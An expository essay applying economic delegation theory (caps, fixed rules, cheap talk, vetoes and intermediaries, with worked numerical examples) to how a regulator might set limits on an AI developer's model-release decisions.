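# When should a regulator let a better-informed firm decide? Delegation theory and AI developers' safety processes

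## What is the problem with letting the better-informed party decide?

Delegation theory is a branch of microeconomics about decisions that one party has the authority to make but another knows more about. The better-informed party usually wants something slightly different, so both its advice and its choices are biased. Kleiner (2026), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, gives the examples of a firm letting a manager set investment levels, the US Congress giving powers to federal agencies, and a regulator letting a monopolist choose its prices. In each case, the party with authority has to decide how much freedom to give the better-informed party.

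Suppose a company has trained a new AI model, and a regulator must decide how freely the company may release it. The possible decisions range on a scale of permissiveness from 0, where the company keeps the model in-house, to 1, where it posts the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download. Intermediate options include access for vetted customers and paid access for the public. The company's staff have spent months testing whether the model can help an amateur break into computer networks, and they have a fair idea of the answer. The regulator has only a short summary that the company wrote.

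Economists call the regulator the principal, the party with the authority to decide. The company is the agent, the better-informed party that the principal may allow to decide in its place. The state is the fact that determines the right decision and that only the company observes. In this case, it is how dangerous the model is. The state can be measured in the same units as the decision, so it is 0.3 if the regulator would choose a permissiveness of 0.3 after seeing all the test results. Before it hears from the company, the regulator has only a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible states. A regulator with no idea how dangerous the model is might think every state between 0 and 1 equally likely.

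The company will not choose what the regulator would, because it earns money from a wide release while much of the damage from a misused model falls on strangers. The bias, written b, is the gap between the decision the company prefers and the one the regulator would choose with the same facts. With a bias of 0.2, a company that knows the state is 0.3 prefers a permissiveness of 0.5. Even a truthful company can be biased in this sense, because b measures only the difference in what the two parties want when they agree on the facts.

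The regulator can set a fixed rule, with one level of permissiveness for every model, whatever the company knows. A rule of 0.5 is much too loose for a model that should get 0.1 and needlessly strict for one that should get 0.9. Alternatively, the regulator can grant full discretion and let the company choose any level. The decision then reflects what the company knows, but it is 0.2 too high, or at the top of the scale if there is no room to go 0.2 higher. The regulator can also grant capped discretion, where the company chooses freely up to a limit, which amounts to requiring a minimum level of safeguards from everyone. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) describes the general trade-off, which is that more discretion makes better use of what the agent knows but weakens the principal's control over a biased decision.

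A single scale is a simplification, because a real release involves many choices at once. Kleiner shows that a principal who bundles two decisions can let the agent go further on one in exchange for restraint on the other. In some of his examples, bundling gives the agent some discretion where two separate rules would give none.

### Hidden information and hidden action

So far the regulator's only handicap is not knowing the test results. Economists call this hidden information, or adverse selection, and distinguish it from hidden action, or moral hazard, where the principal cannot see what the agent does. Levinthal (1984), in *A Survey of Agency Models of Organizations*, points out that if neither problem were present, conflicting goals would be no great obstacle, since the parties could write a contract that spelled everything out.

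In the release case, the company's effort on safety is a hidden action. Outsiders don't see how many hours the testers work, or whether anyone reads the monitoring software's alerts overnight. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Bengt Holmström writes the simplest version of the problem as x = e + ε. The result x, which everyone can see, is the agent's effort e plus noise ε that the agent does not control. A developer whose model causes no incident in its first year may therefore have been careful or lucky.

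By what Holmström calls the informativeness principle, an additional signal has value if and only if it provides information about the agent's action beyond what the result already provides. His example is burglary insurance. An insurer learns something about a customer's locks from the fact that a break-in occurred. If the size of the loss has nothing to do with the locks, the insurer learns nothing more about the customer's precautions from it, and so should charge a deductible and pay the rest of the damage in full. Similarly, a developer's test logs are useful to a regulator if they reveal care, or a lack of it, that the incident record does not.

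A safety process involves both hidden information and hidden action, and the two interact. The tests produce the hidden information, but how thoroughly the company runs them is a hidden action, and a company that tests lightly has less to conceal because it knows less. The regulator cannot always solve the two problems separately. Levinthal describes 1980 work by the game theorist Roger Myerson on agents who have private information and also take private decisions. A scheme can fail even if such an agent has no reason to lie when it plans to obey and no reason to disobey when it has told the truth, because the agent may still gain by lying and disobeying together. For example, a developer might gain little by understating the danger if the wider release comes with expensive monitoring, and little by skipping the monitoring under a narrow release, but it could make a substantial profit by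 doing both.

Basic delegation theory deals only with hidden information. Levinthal lists as one limitation of Holmström's model that it assumes the decision will be carried out. That assumption is mild for a spending limit or a price, but stronger for safeguards that people have to operate every day. The basic models therefore apply better to choosing safeguards than to maintaining them.

### Why the theory leaves money out

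A regulator that can pay and charge the firm can give it a reason to report its costs truthfully. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) considers a monopolist that alone knows its costs and so has reason to overstate them. The paper derives the best policy that bases both the price and a subsidy on the firm's reported cost and never lets the firm gain by misreporting. The drawback is that, when the regulator cares more about consumers than about profit, every firm except the one with the lowest possible cost charges more than its marginal cost.

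An AI regulator with the same powers could charge the company a levy that rises with each step towards open release by the same amount as the expected harm to the public. The company would then have to consider the public's losses as well as its own, and would choose roughly what the regulator would have chosen.

Regulators often cannot do this. The first reason given in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) is that regulators frequently have no authority to tax or subsidize firms. The paper's other reasons concern access fees and sign-up bonuses for a utility's customers, and do not obviously apply to AI. Levinthal mentions that limited liability and bankruptcy limit what a principal can make an agent pay. This seems the more serious obstacle where the worst outcomes are very bad, because a company cannot pay in full for harm that exceeds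 everything it owns.

Delegation models leave out money only in the sense that no payment varies with the company's report or with its choice inside the permitted range. A regulator may still fine a company for stepping outside that range, and every model of delegation implicitly relies on some such penalty. Leaving out varying payments is still a little too strict, because a regulator can make some choices more burdensome than others. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, studied a principal who can attach useless paperwork to certain actions, and found that the best arrangement sometimes includes it. By the same logic, a regulator could demand a much longer safety report for a more open release, although in their model the principal bears part of the burden, since an agent who expects the paperwork wants something in return for taking the job.

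Without payments, the regulator only has to choose which decisions to allow. Suppose it drew up a table showing how permissive it would be in response to each report the company could send. The company would find the decision it liked best and send whichever report produced it, so all that matters is which decisions appear in the table. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, therefore model the contract as a set of allowed decisions, which the principal commits to and from which the agent picks its favourite. A law that tells firms to write their own safety plans within stated limits defines such a set.

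Removing the payments changes which policy is best. A price cap lets a monopolist choose any price up to a limit, and it is not the best policy in the standard Baron and Myerson model, which includes payments. Amador and Bagwell remove them and find that a price cap becomes the best policy under certain conditions on demand and on the spread of possible costs.

### Why the regulator has to keep its word

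Delegation works only if the regulator sticks to the set of decisions it announced, and it will often be tempted not to. Suppose the company's bias is still 0.2 and the regulator allows anything up to 0.8. If the company chooses 0.6, the regulator can infer that the state is 0.4, because a company with this bias picks 0.6 only in that state. The regulator would then like to order 0.4 instead.

If the regulator cuts the developer's choice by 0.2, it gains only once. The next developer with the same test results expects the cut and chooses 0.8 to end up at 0.6. But developers with much safer models also choose 0.8, so the regulator can no longer tell them apart. Choices that used to reveal the state have become cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make without penalty and nobody can check. According to Levinthal's account of his work, Holmström concluded more generally that the agent's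 choice is informative only because the principal will honour it, so the principal does best to stick to its policy even though it will occasionally regret the result.

Kleiner observes that even the best cap is too low in some states, where the principal and the agent would both prefer to go higher. A developer whose model calls for 0.95 is held to 0.8, which leaves both the developer and the regulator worse off. But a regulator that grants exceptions on a company's word soon has no cap, because every developer whose state is above 0.6 would like more than 0.8 and can make the same claim.

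This argument applies only to revisions that use a firm's own choice or candour against it, or that reward an unsupported plea. A regulator could still lower the limit for everyone after learning from an independent accident investigation that a whole class of models is more dangerous than anyone thought. In practice, a company may find it hard to tell which kind of revision it faces, and a regulator under public pressure after an incident may not be sure either. That is a reason to put the limits, and the grounds for changing them, somewhere hard to alter, such as a statute.

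### Holmström's question

Holmström had met the problem before he studied economics. In 1972 he went to work for Ahlström, a Finnish conglomerate with around 30 factories, where his job was to collect data for a very large mathematical model that headquarters wanted to use to plan investment. The factory managers understood that their numbers would affect how much money they got. In *Bengt Holmström*, his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Prize website, he recalls that they were trying to work out how to game the model in favour of projects they honestly thought were right for their factories. He persuaded the company to drop the model, then built small ones for the factories' own use. The factories had less incentive to distort the data because they were now in charge.

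This account is one man's memory of one company, and he also credits the improvement to explaining his models to the managers and asking what was missing from them. The conflict over investment money continued, because handing over a decision removes the reason to lie about it but not the reason to want more than one's share. In the Nobel lecture, he describes his attempt to fix that conflict by making factories pay a market-like price for their funds as a failure.

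In his doctoral work at Stanford, Bengt Holmström asked when a principal should delegate to an informed agent, and how far. His working paper *On Decentralization, Incentives and Control* dates from 1977, and a fuller treatment, *On The Theory of Delegation*, came out in 1984. Economists cite one year or the other as the start of the field.

Levinthal reports that delegation gains nothing if the agent knows nothing that the principal does not, and that the principal should delegate completely if the two want the same thing. Holmström offered a simple test for the cases in between. Suppose the regulator would set 0.5 on its own and is considering allowing 0.3 as well. If the regulator also prefers 0.3 whenever the company does, offering both is better than insisting on 0.5. This condition holds for a company that leans towards openness, since it chooses the stricter 0.3 only when its results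 are bad. The test does not identify every choice worth allowing, because the best set may also contain choices that the principal regrets as soon as the agent makes them.

Holmström's results also require the two parties' preferences to be what he called coherent, meaning that as the facts change, the decisions they prefer move in the same direction. Worse test results, for example, should make the company want more caution, even if less than the regulator wants. Without coherence, delegation is often worthless. This condition could fail for AI. If the ability that makes a model dangerous is also the one customers will pay for, a company may be most eager to release the model widely when the regulator is most worried about it.

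In an example where the decision was how much of a good to produce, Holmström found that a better-informed agent should get more freedom. The permitted range always included the quantity an uninformed principal would have picked. Levinthal warns that this link between information and freedom does not hold in general, and cites cases where better information reduces the agent's freedom and leaves both sides worse off.

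How far a regulator should delegate therefore depends first on the firm's bias, and a small numerical model can locate the point at which the bias is too large for discretion to be worth anything. It also depends on how much of what the firm knows is verifiable, meaning that an outsider can establish its truth at some cost. In Holmström's setting none of it is verifiable, and the regulator sees only the firm's choice. If the regulator could check every test result for free, it would have no reason to delegate, since it could learn the state and set the permissiveness itself. A regulator can safely trust a firm with a small bias even if it cannot check the firm's facts, but when the bias is large, it needs checkable facts to do much more than impose a fixed rule.

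## When does discretion beat a fixed rule?

Most results on delegation build on one small model, which goes back to Holmström's work of the 1970s. In this model, s is the state and d is the decision. The regulator considers every state between 0 and 1 equally likely, and its loss is the squared distance between decision and state, (d − s)². A release that is 0.2 too permissive gives it a loss of 0.04, and one that is 0.4 too permissive gives it four times that loss. The firm's loss is the squared distance between d and s + b, where b is the firm's bias. The firm knows the state exactly, and its bias is the same in every state.

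### Three policies and their losses

The best fixed rule is 0.5, the average state. Its expected loss is the average of (0.5 − s)² over all states, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. This is also the variance of the state, the usual measure of the regulator's uncertainty.

Under full discretion the firm chooses s + b, which is b too high in every state, so the loss is always b². If the scale ends at 1, the firm cannot always overshoot by the full b, and the expected loss is a little smaller, b² − (2/3)b³. The literature normally leaves out this correction, as do the figures below except where noted.

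Under capped discretion the firm chooses s + b up to a limit, and the best limit is 1 − b. With a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.8. If the state is below 0.6, the firm gets what it wants and the regulator loses 0.04. If the state is above 0.6, the firm would go above 0.8, but the cap prevents it. All those models end up at 0.8, which ranges from 0.2 too loose to 0.2 too strict depending on the state, and their average loss is about 0.013. Weighting the two groups by their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, gives an expected loss of 0.029, compared with 0.040 under full discretion.

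The same steps work for any b up to 0.5. With probability 1 − 2b the cap doesn't bind and the loss is b². With probability 2b the cap binds and the average loss is b²/3. The expected loss is (1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³, which simplifies to b² − (4/3)b³.

The best cap is 1 − b because the cap works as a fixed rule for the models it affects. With squared loss, the best single decision for any group of states is their average, and the states from 0.6 to 1 average 0.8. Raising the cap slightly would move every firm at the cap up with it, which helps where the state is above 0.8 and hurts where it is below. These effects cancel only when the cap equals the average. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) shows that, in general, the best cap equals the average state among the cases in which it binds, and that a larger bias always means a lower cap. The regulator needs no lower limit because a firm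 that leans upwards never wants less than b.

| Bias b | Loss under the fixed rule | Loss under full discretion | Best cap | Loss under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.360 | 0.5 (the rule itself) | 0.083 |

Full discretion beats the rule when b² is less than 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.29. If the scale ends at 1, the limit rises to about 0.33, and in the middle row of the table the loss under full discretion would be 0.072, slightly less than under the rule. In either case, the result depends on how large the firm's bias is relative to the regulator's uncertainty.

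A cap remains useful at higher levels of bias than full discretion does. At a bias of 0.29, where full discretion has lost its advantage, the best cap still cuts the loss by almost 40% compared with the rule. That reduction falls to about 10% at a bias of 0.4 and to nothing at 0.5. A firm with the most dangerous possible model, at s = 0, wants a permissiveness of b, so once b reaches 0.5, even that firm wants at least as much as the regulator would have allowed knowing nothing. A cap at 0.5 then binds in every state, and the firm's choice no longer depends on what it knows.

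### When the regulator is unsure of the bias

The best cap depends on the firm's bias, b, which a regulator can only estimate. But the regulator doesn't need an estimate to compare an exact rule of 0.5 with a cap of 0.5. By Holmström's test, every option below 0.5 is worth allowing to a firm that leans towards openness, so the cap never does worse than the rule. With a bias of 0.1, the regulator's expected loss is 0.046 under the cap, compared with 0.083 under the rule.

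That argument holds without a uniform state or squared loss, but it assumes that the firm errs only towards permissiveness. A developer that fears lawsuits or bad press might withhold a harmless model that would benefit the public, and an exact rule would prevent that. For severe risks, excess caution seems a less pressing worry than excess permissiveness.

The regulator's estimate of the firm's bias matters once it considers a cap above 0.5. Suppose it believes the bias is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9. If the bias is really 0.3, the loss is 0.063, somewhat worse than the 0.054 under the best cap but still better than the rule. If the bias is really 0.6, the loss is 0.180, more than twice that of the rule. The opposite mistake does less harm. If the regulator sets the cap at 0.5 because it fears a bias of 0.6, and the bias is really 0.1, the loss is 0.046 instead of 0.009. In this model, then,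 a regulator that is very unsure of the firm's aims should lean towards the tighter cap.

### Gaps and tiers

Ball and Gao credit Holmström with proving that, in the uniform model, an unbroken range of options is best, so the regulator gains nothing by allowing only a strict option and a loose one. Kleiner obtains the same result for any constant bias and any log-concave distribution of states (roughly, one with a single peak and no heavy tails), even if the regulator can use lotteries. So for a single decision in the uniform model, discretion can't beat a fixed rule once the bias reaches 0.5, whatever menu the regulator offers.

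Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the regulator creates a gap by removing the options between 0.4 and 0.6. Firms with states from 0.2 to 0.3 move down to 0.4, which makes their choices less biased, while firms with states from 0.3 to 0.4 move up to 0.6, which makes theirs more biased. Because loss is the square of the error, the larger errors add more loss than the smaller ones remove, and the average loss across these firms rises from 0.040 to 0.043.

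If models in the lower half of that stretch were twice as common as those in the upper half, the average loss would fall to 0.037 and the gap would benefit the regulator. The gap would also help if errors about lower-half models did the regulator twice as much harm. Amador and Bagwell (2013) derive the general version of this test in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*. Removing middle options is less likely to help when higher states are more common, when the bias is greater in those states, or when the principal's loss curves more steeply relative to the agent's.

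Gaps also help when the firm responds too weakly to the facts. Melumad and Shibano found in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991) that with enough disagreement, the best decision rule jumps from one level to another. In Ball and Gao's summary, a single range is best unless the bias changes a great deal with the state, in which case the best menu has just two options. Suppose the regulator wants a level that rises evenly from 0 for the most dangerous model to 1 for the safest, while the developer wants one that rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Full discretion costs the regulator 0.030. If the regulator offers only 0.25 and 0.75, the developer takes 0.25 whenever the state is below 0.5 and 0.75 otherwise. The loss falls to 0.021 because the developer can no longer choose a level in the middle.

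Alonso and Matouschek worked out the best set of options for general distributions of the state and for any bias that varies continuously with it. They found that a single range with no gaps is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Gaps therefore help mostly when the firm's preferences are poorly aligned with the regulator's, or when its bias is concentrated in particular cases.

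Real regulations usually have a few tiers rather than a continuous range, and the loss from this is small. With the constant bias of 0.3 from the table, a regulator that offers only 0.34 and 0.66 loses 0.058, close to the 0.054 of the best cap. But the regulator has to account for the firm's bias when it places the tiers. Only firms with states below 0.2 choose the strict tier, and the right level for their models averages 0.1. If the regulator set the strict tier at 0.1 and the other at 0.6, the average for the remaining models, only firms with states below 0.05 would choose the strict one.

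Tiers can also be best when the facts come in a few grades, such as "passed" and "failed". *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that the best sets of permitted choices then have a different structure from Holmström's, and approach his as the number of grades grows.

### Price caps and tariff caps

The main regulatory application of these results is the price cap on a monopolist. The decision is the price, the state is the firm's cost, and the bias is the mark-up the firm would like to charge. Alonso and Matouschek were the first to treat the problem as delegation. They assumed that demand falls linearly with price and that the regulator cares about the total gains to consumers and the firm. Squared loss follows from those assumptions, because the economic waste is proportional to the squared gap between price and cost.

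Suppose demand reaches zero at a price of $10 and the unit cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $6. A monopolist charges halfway between its cost and $10, so a firm with a cost of $2 wants to charge $6 and a firm with a cost of $6 wants to charge $8. No firm wants to charge less than $5, so a cap of $3 binds for every firm. The average cost is also $3, so by the averaging condition $3 is the best cap.

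Half of the possible firms would lose money on every unit at that price. Alonso and Matouschek assumed that the firm produces anyway. Amador and Bagwell let it shut down in their later work on monopoly. If the regulator has to keep every possible firm in business, it must raise the cap to the highest-cost firm's break-even price, which is $6 in the example. Firms with costs below $2 then charge less than the cap, so the rule gives them real discretion instead of fixing a single price. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk also find that the cap is higher when the firm can leave, for linear demand and any single-peaked distribution of costs.

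The answer may change again if the regulator can accept some closures. Amador and Bagwell add a fixed cost of production to an example like this one and find that the regulator should let the highest-cost firms close and hold all the others to one price. A tighter cap lowers the price most firms charge, but consumers lose everything they would have gained from each firm that closes.

An agent's ability to leave has a similar effect outside monopoly pricing. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, show that with a constant bias and a log-concave distribution, the principal grants the agent more discretion when the agent has better outside options. A developer that can launch in another country may therefore get a looser cap even if its aims match the public's no better. The comparison with monopoly is imperfect because a utility that closes stops serving its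 customers, whereas a developer that leaves may still create the same risk from abroad.

A regulator that can tax a monopolist but not subsidize it can make a price cap less strict. Wei and Zou (2025) give conditions under which the best policy leaves prices below a benchmark untaxed and taxes higher prices at increasing rates, which may become prohibitive. A firm with an unusually strong case for a higher price could then exceed the benchmark by paying the tax, so the regulator would not have to rely on the firm's word.

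Tariff caps are the same arrangement among governments. Members of the World Trade Organization commit to maximum tariffs and often charge less. In the 2013 paper, Amador and Bagwell treat each government as an agent that privately knows how hard its domestic industries are lobbying for protection, and whose tariff harms its trading partners. A cap is the best agreement under fairly mild conditions, for instance if higher levels of pressure are at least as likely as lower ones and the government's payoff is never more than twice as sharply curved as the joint payoff. A government charges the maximum when the pressure is high and less when it is low. The agent's information affects the outcome only when it chooses below the cap, so such choices don't show that the cap is too loose.

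### Linking two decisions

Kleiner shows that the rule suggested by the last row of the table, to ignore what the firm knows and fix the answer when the bias is large, holds only for a decision that stands alone.

Suppose the firm has two models, with independent and uniformly distributed states, and a bias of 0.6 on both. If the regulator treats the models separately, it sets a fixed rule of 0.5 for each. It could instead require the two levels of permissiveness to add up to 1 and let the firm divide the total. The firm would like both levels to be higher, but it can raise one only by lowering the other by the same amount. The equal biases therefore cancel out, and the firm's choice depends only on how much safer it thinks one model is than the other. It sets the difference between the levels equal to the difference between the states.

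If the states are 0.8 and 0.2, the firm chooses 0.8 and 0.2, as the regulator would. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, it chooses 0.7 and 0.3, both too strict by 0.2. If both are 0.2, it chooses 0.5 for each, which is too loose by 0.3. Each decision is wrong by half the difference between 1 and the sum of the states. However large the bias, the expected loss per decision is 1/24, or about 0.042, which is half the loss under the fixed rule.

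Kleiner proves that fixing the sum is the best policy once the bias reaches 0.5, both for uniform states and for independent draws from any single symmetric, log-concave distribution. For smaller biases, the best set has a curved boundary, so the rate at which the firm can exchange one decision for the other varies. A fixed sum still beats two separate caps once the bias exceeds 0.25.

Adding more decisions reduces the loss per decision further. With n independent decisions and a fixed total, it is 1/(12n), if the firm may go slightly beyond the ends of the scale when necessary. With ten decisions, it is 0.008, about the same as under the best cap for a bias of 0.1. Kleiner credits the economist Alex Frankel with the general result that, under a suitable budget, the loss per decision tends towards zero as the number of independent decisions grows.

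A regulator can use such a budget without observing the states, but it must see every decision in the bundle and measure them all in comparable units. It must also know how the biases compare, since Kleiner shows that the best budget weights each decision in proportion to its bias. Suppose the bias is 0.6 for one model and 0.2 for the other, and the regulator fixes the unweighted sum of the two decisions at 1. The firm shifts permissiveness towards the model it is keener to release, and the average loss is 0.082, hardly better than under two fixed rules. Fixing the first decision and capping the second would reduce the average loss to 0.056.

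The firm must also care about everything in the bundle. Otherwise, a developer could add a model it never meant to sell, withhold it, and use the whole budget on the other one. To prevent this, the regulator would have to know something about the developer's commercial plans.

Finally, the states must be reasonably independent. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the loss rises from 0.042 to 0.063, and if the two models are always equally dangerous, linking gains nothing. One developer's models often share data, methods and staff, so their dangers are probably somewhat correlated. From a budget, the regulator can learn which of a company's models is safer but not whether they are all too dangerous, which may be the more important question.

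### How much depends on the uniform state and squared loss

With squared loss and a constant bias b, the regulator's expected loss is b² under full discretion and the variance of the state under the best fixed rule, whatever the state's distribution. Full discretion is therefore better when the size of the bias is less than the state's standard deviation, which is 0.29 in the uniform case.

The limit on bias is different for capped discretion. In Ball and Gao's more general setting, some discretion is worthwhile if the firm's preferred decision in the worst state is below what the regulator would choose with no information. If the bias b is constant, it must be smaller than the distance from the worst state to the average one. Suppose safe models are more common, with the probability rising linearly from zero at s = 0. The average state is then 2/3, and a cap beats the rule for any bias below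 2/3. If dangerous models are more common, with the probability falling linearly to zero at s = 1, the limit is 1/3. Full discretion stops beating the rule at a bias of about 0.24 in both cases.

A regulator that thinks most models are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous has more reason to prefer a cap to a fixed rule. A fixed rule would be loose because the regulator would set it to suit the average model. Even a heavily biased firm would hold back a very dangerous model more than that rule requires.

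In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study a principal that deals with a succession of agents and whose only reason to keep its word is its concern for future dealings. They find that when the bias is small, letting the agent choose up to a threshold is best for almost all distributions.

Squared loss is the more doubtful assumption for AI, because under it a release that is 0.2 too loose is no worse than one that is 0.2 too strict. If being too loose is instead nine times as bad as being too strict by the same amount, the best fixed rule falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Full discretion then beats the fixed rule only when the bias is below 0.14, and a cap beats it only when the bias is below 0.25. Both limits are half what they were. For a bias of 0.1, the best cap drops from 0.9 to 0.7.

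Squared loss also gives an error about a dangerous model the same weight as an error about a safe one. This matters because a cap binds only for the safest models. With a bias of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, the developer of a model that should get 0.1 releases it at 0.3, which the cap allows. A regulator that cares most about dangerous models can lower the cap or remove some of the options just above the strictest ones, but either change makes some safer models less available than they should be.

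## Can the regulator ask the firm and keep the decision?

A regulator that is reluctant to let the firm choose, even under a cap, could instead ask the firm how dangerous its model is and then decide for itself how permissive to be. How well this works depends mostly on whether anyone can check the firm's answer.

### What a biased firm can credibly say

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a better-informed sender whose message can't be checked and a receiver with different aims who then chooses what to do. They found that the sender in effect divides the possible states into categories and reveals only which category the true state falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

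The uniform model with a bias of 0.1 shows why. The developer cannot credibly report the exact state, because if the regulator believed the report, every developer would have a reason to add 0.1. Nor can it credibly report only whether the state is below 0.5 ("dangerous") or above it ("safe"). A regulator that believed this report would choose the average of the reported half, 0.25 or 0.75. A developer with a state of 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it would falsely say "safe", as would every other developer with a state between 0.4 and 0.5.

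A regulator that expects this will lower its response to "safe" from 0.75 to 0.7 and its response to "dangerous" from 0.25 to 0.2. But then developers with states above 0.35 prefer to say "safe". The boundary keeps falling until it reaches 0.3, where the regulator chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A developer exactly at the boundary wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by switching its report. "Safe" now covers more than twice as many models as "dangerous", so the regulator learns much less from hearing it.

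*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the general formulas. Each category is 4b longer than the one below it. With N categories, the regulator's expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss if the categories were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. N categories are possible only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)), which is 0.083 for three categories and 0.25 for two. Once b reaches 0.25, the "dangerous" category has zero length, so every developer says "safe" and the regulator may as well set 0.5 without asking.

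| Bias b | Most categories possible | Loss from asking | Loss under full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The regulator bears the losses from asking even in the best equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores whatever the developer says, so the developer has no reason to say anything meaningful. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that delegation avoids this risk, at least in the setting it studies.

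Because categories disappear one at a time, the quality of advice falls in steps as the bias grows. Jain and Roy study a case where the bias depends on news that neither side has yet. In their example, a regional manager wants a larger factory than headquarters does, especially if demand will be strong, and headquarters can commission a public forecast of demand before asking her about local conditions. If the forecast fully revealed demand, she could convey five categories of local conditions after a forecast of weak demand and nothing after a forecast of strong demand. Headquarters does better with a less precise forecast, which leaves her able to convey either four categories or two. The gains are modest, up to about 10% of headquarters' loss in their main calculations. A regulator would also struggle to use this method, because an AI developer probably knows more than the regulator about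 demand for its products.

### Why handing over the decision does better

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared asking with delegating and found that the principal should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty about the right decision. In the uniform model, full discretion beats asking at every bias where the firm's answer is informative. At a bias of 0.3, asking beats full discretion only because the regulator ignores the answer, and a fixed rule would do just as well.

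The explanation is that a firm with full discretion makes a biased decision, but one that still responds to everything it knows. When the regulator asks the firm and then decides, its decision is right on average for each category, but it treats very different models alike. At a bias of 0.1, for example, a model that should get 0.35 and one that should get 0.95 both get 0.65.

Asking the firm does worst relative to full discretion when the bias, b, is small. As b approaches zero, the loss under full discretion shrinks as b², while the loss from asking shrinks only roughly in proportion to b. With a bias of 0.01, the developer can convey seven categories, but the regulator loses 0.0033, about 33 times as much as under full discretion. A regulator that trusts a firm's motives enough to rely on its unverified word should usually be willing to let it decide.

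That conclusion depends on the regulator being able to choose any level. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies a principal who can only say yes or no. Suppose the only options are 0 and 1 and the bias is 0.1. The developer recommends 1 whenever its state is above 0.4. The average state behind that recommendation is 0.7, so the regulator follows it. The regulator also follows a recommendation of 0, where the average is 0.2, so the outcome is the same as if the developer had decided. The regulator would like to choose a level slightly below the developer's recommendation, but with two options it can't, so the developer has less reason to hide what it knows.

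Garfagnini and colleagues find that asking and delegating are equivalent in this way as long as the recommendation is persuasive. If the bias is so large that the principal would ignore the recommendation, keeping the decision is better. They also show that asking is strictly better when the principal has some evidence of its own, because the principal can overrule the agent if that evidence is strong and follow the agent's advice if the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator that runs its own tests and only has to approve or refuse a release therefore has good reason to keep the decision.

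Asking can also be better than delegating when the expert chooses what to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who can investigate what matters to him, what matters to the decision-maker, or both. He learns only what serves his own purposes if he will make the decision himself, but if he has to persuade the decision-maker, he knows she will discount advice based on such information. In some cases this leads him to gather facts that are equally useful to both, which makes asking the better choice. A developer that controls its own release might concentrate on testing whether a model will embarrass it, whereas one that has to convince a regulator has more reason to test for harm to others.

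### Vetoes and intermediaries

A regulator can keep some control by holding a veto. The developer proposes a level of permissiveness, and the regulator either accepts it or imposes a default, such as no release at all. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict is extreme.

Developers of the more dangerous models have a reason to hide their state. With a bias of 0.1, a developer whose state is 0.05 would like to propose 0.15. The regulator would refuse if it could infer the state from this proposal, because 0.05 is closer to the default of 0 than to 0.15. So the developer proposes something that developers of safer models also propose. In one equilibrium of the uniform model, every developer with a state below 0.2 proposes 0.2, those between 0.2 and 0.3 propose 0.4, and the rest propose exactly what they want. The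 regulator accepts every proposal, but it still loses 0.012, compared with 0.010 without a veto, because the threat of refusal has made the proposals less informative.

When the conflict of interest is extreme, the regulator needs the protection of a veto. If the bias is 0.6, full discretion gives the regulator very bad results, but a regulator with a veto and a default of 0.5 can refuse every proposal and do no worse than under the fixed rule.

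Later work questioned how general Dessein's result is. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argues that it fails in a reasonable model of investment. As Garfagnini and colleagues summarize his finding, a veto can beat delegation even when the bias is small, because it discourages the agent from proposing certain poor projects. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, shows that if the principal can choose the default freely, a veto can produce any outcome that gives the agent no reason to misreport.

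In the uniform model, suppose the bias is 0.1 and the default is 0.9. The regulator accepts every proposal below 0.9, because the default would be further from the right level, and refuses anything higher, because the default would be closer. This reproduces the best cap exactly, and the regulator never has to act against its own judgement. The arrangement would be strange for AI, however, because refusing a developer's plan would mean ordering it to release the model almost openly. In practice, a refusal usually means that the model stays in-house, which is the default that caused the problem.

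Dessein also suggested delegating to an intermediary whose aims lie between those of the two parties. Suppose the developer's bias is 0.3 and the regulator gives the decision to a standards body with a bias of 0.15. The developer would tell the regulator nothing, but it is only 0.15 away from the standards body, so it can credibly tell the body whether the state is below 0.2. The body chooses 0.25 if it is and 0.75 otherwise. This decision is somewhat biased but better informed than the regulator's own would be. The regulator's loss is 0.066, which is lower than under a fixed rule, full discretion or direct questions.

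In the uniform model, such an intermediary helps only for biases between about 0.17 and 0.35. A well-chosen cap does better than the intermediary, with a loss of 0.054 in the example. An intermediary is therefore most useful to a regulator that cannot commit to a cap. The regulator must also know the intermediary's bias. If a standards body depends on developers for its income, its bias may move towards theirs, and it then offers little more than full discretion does.

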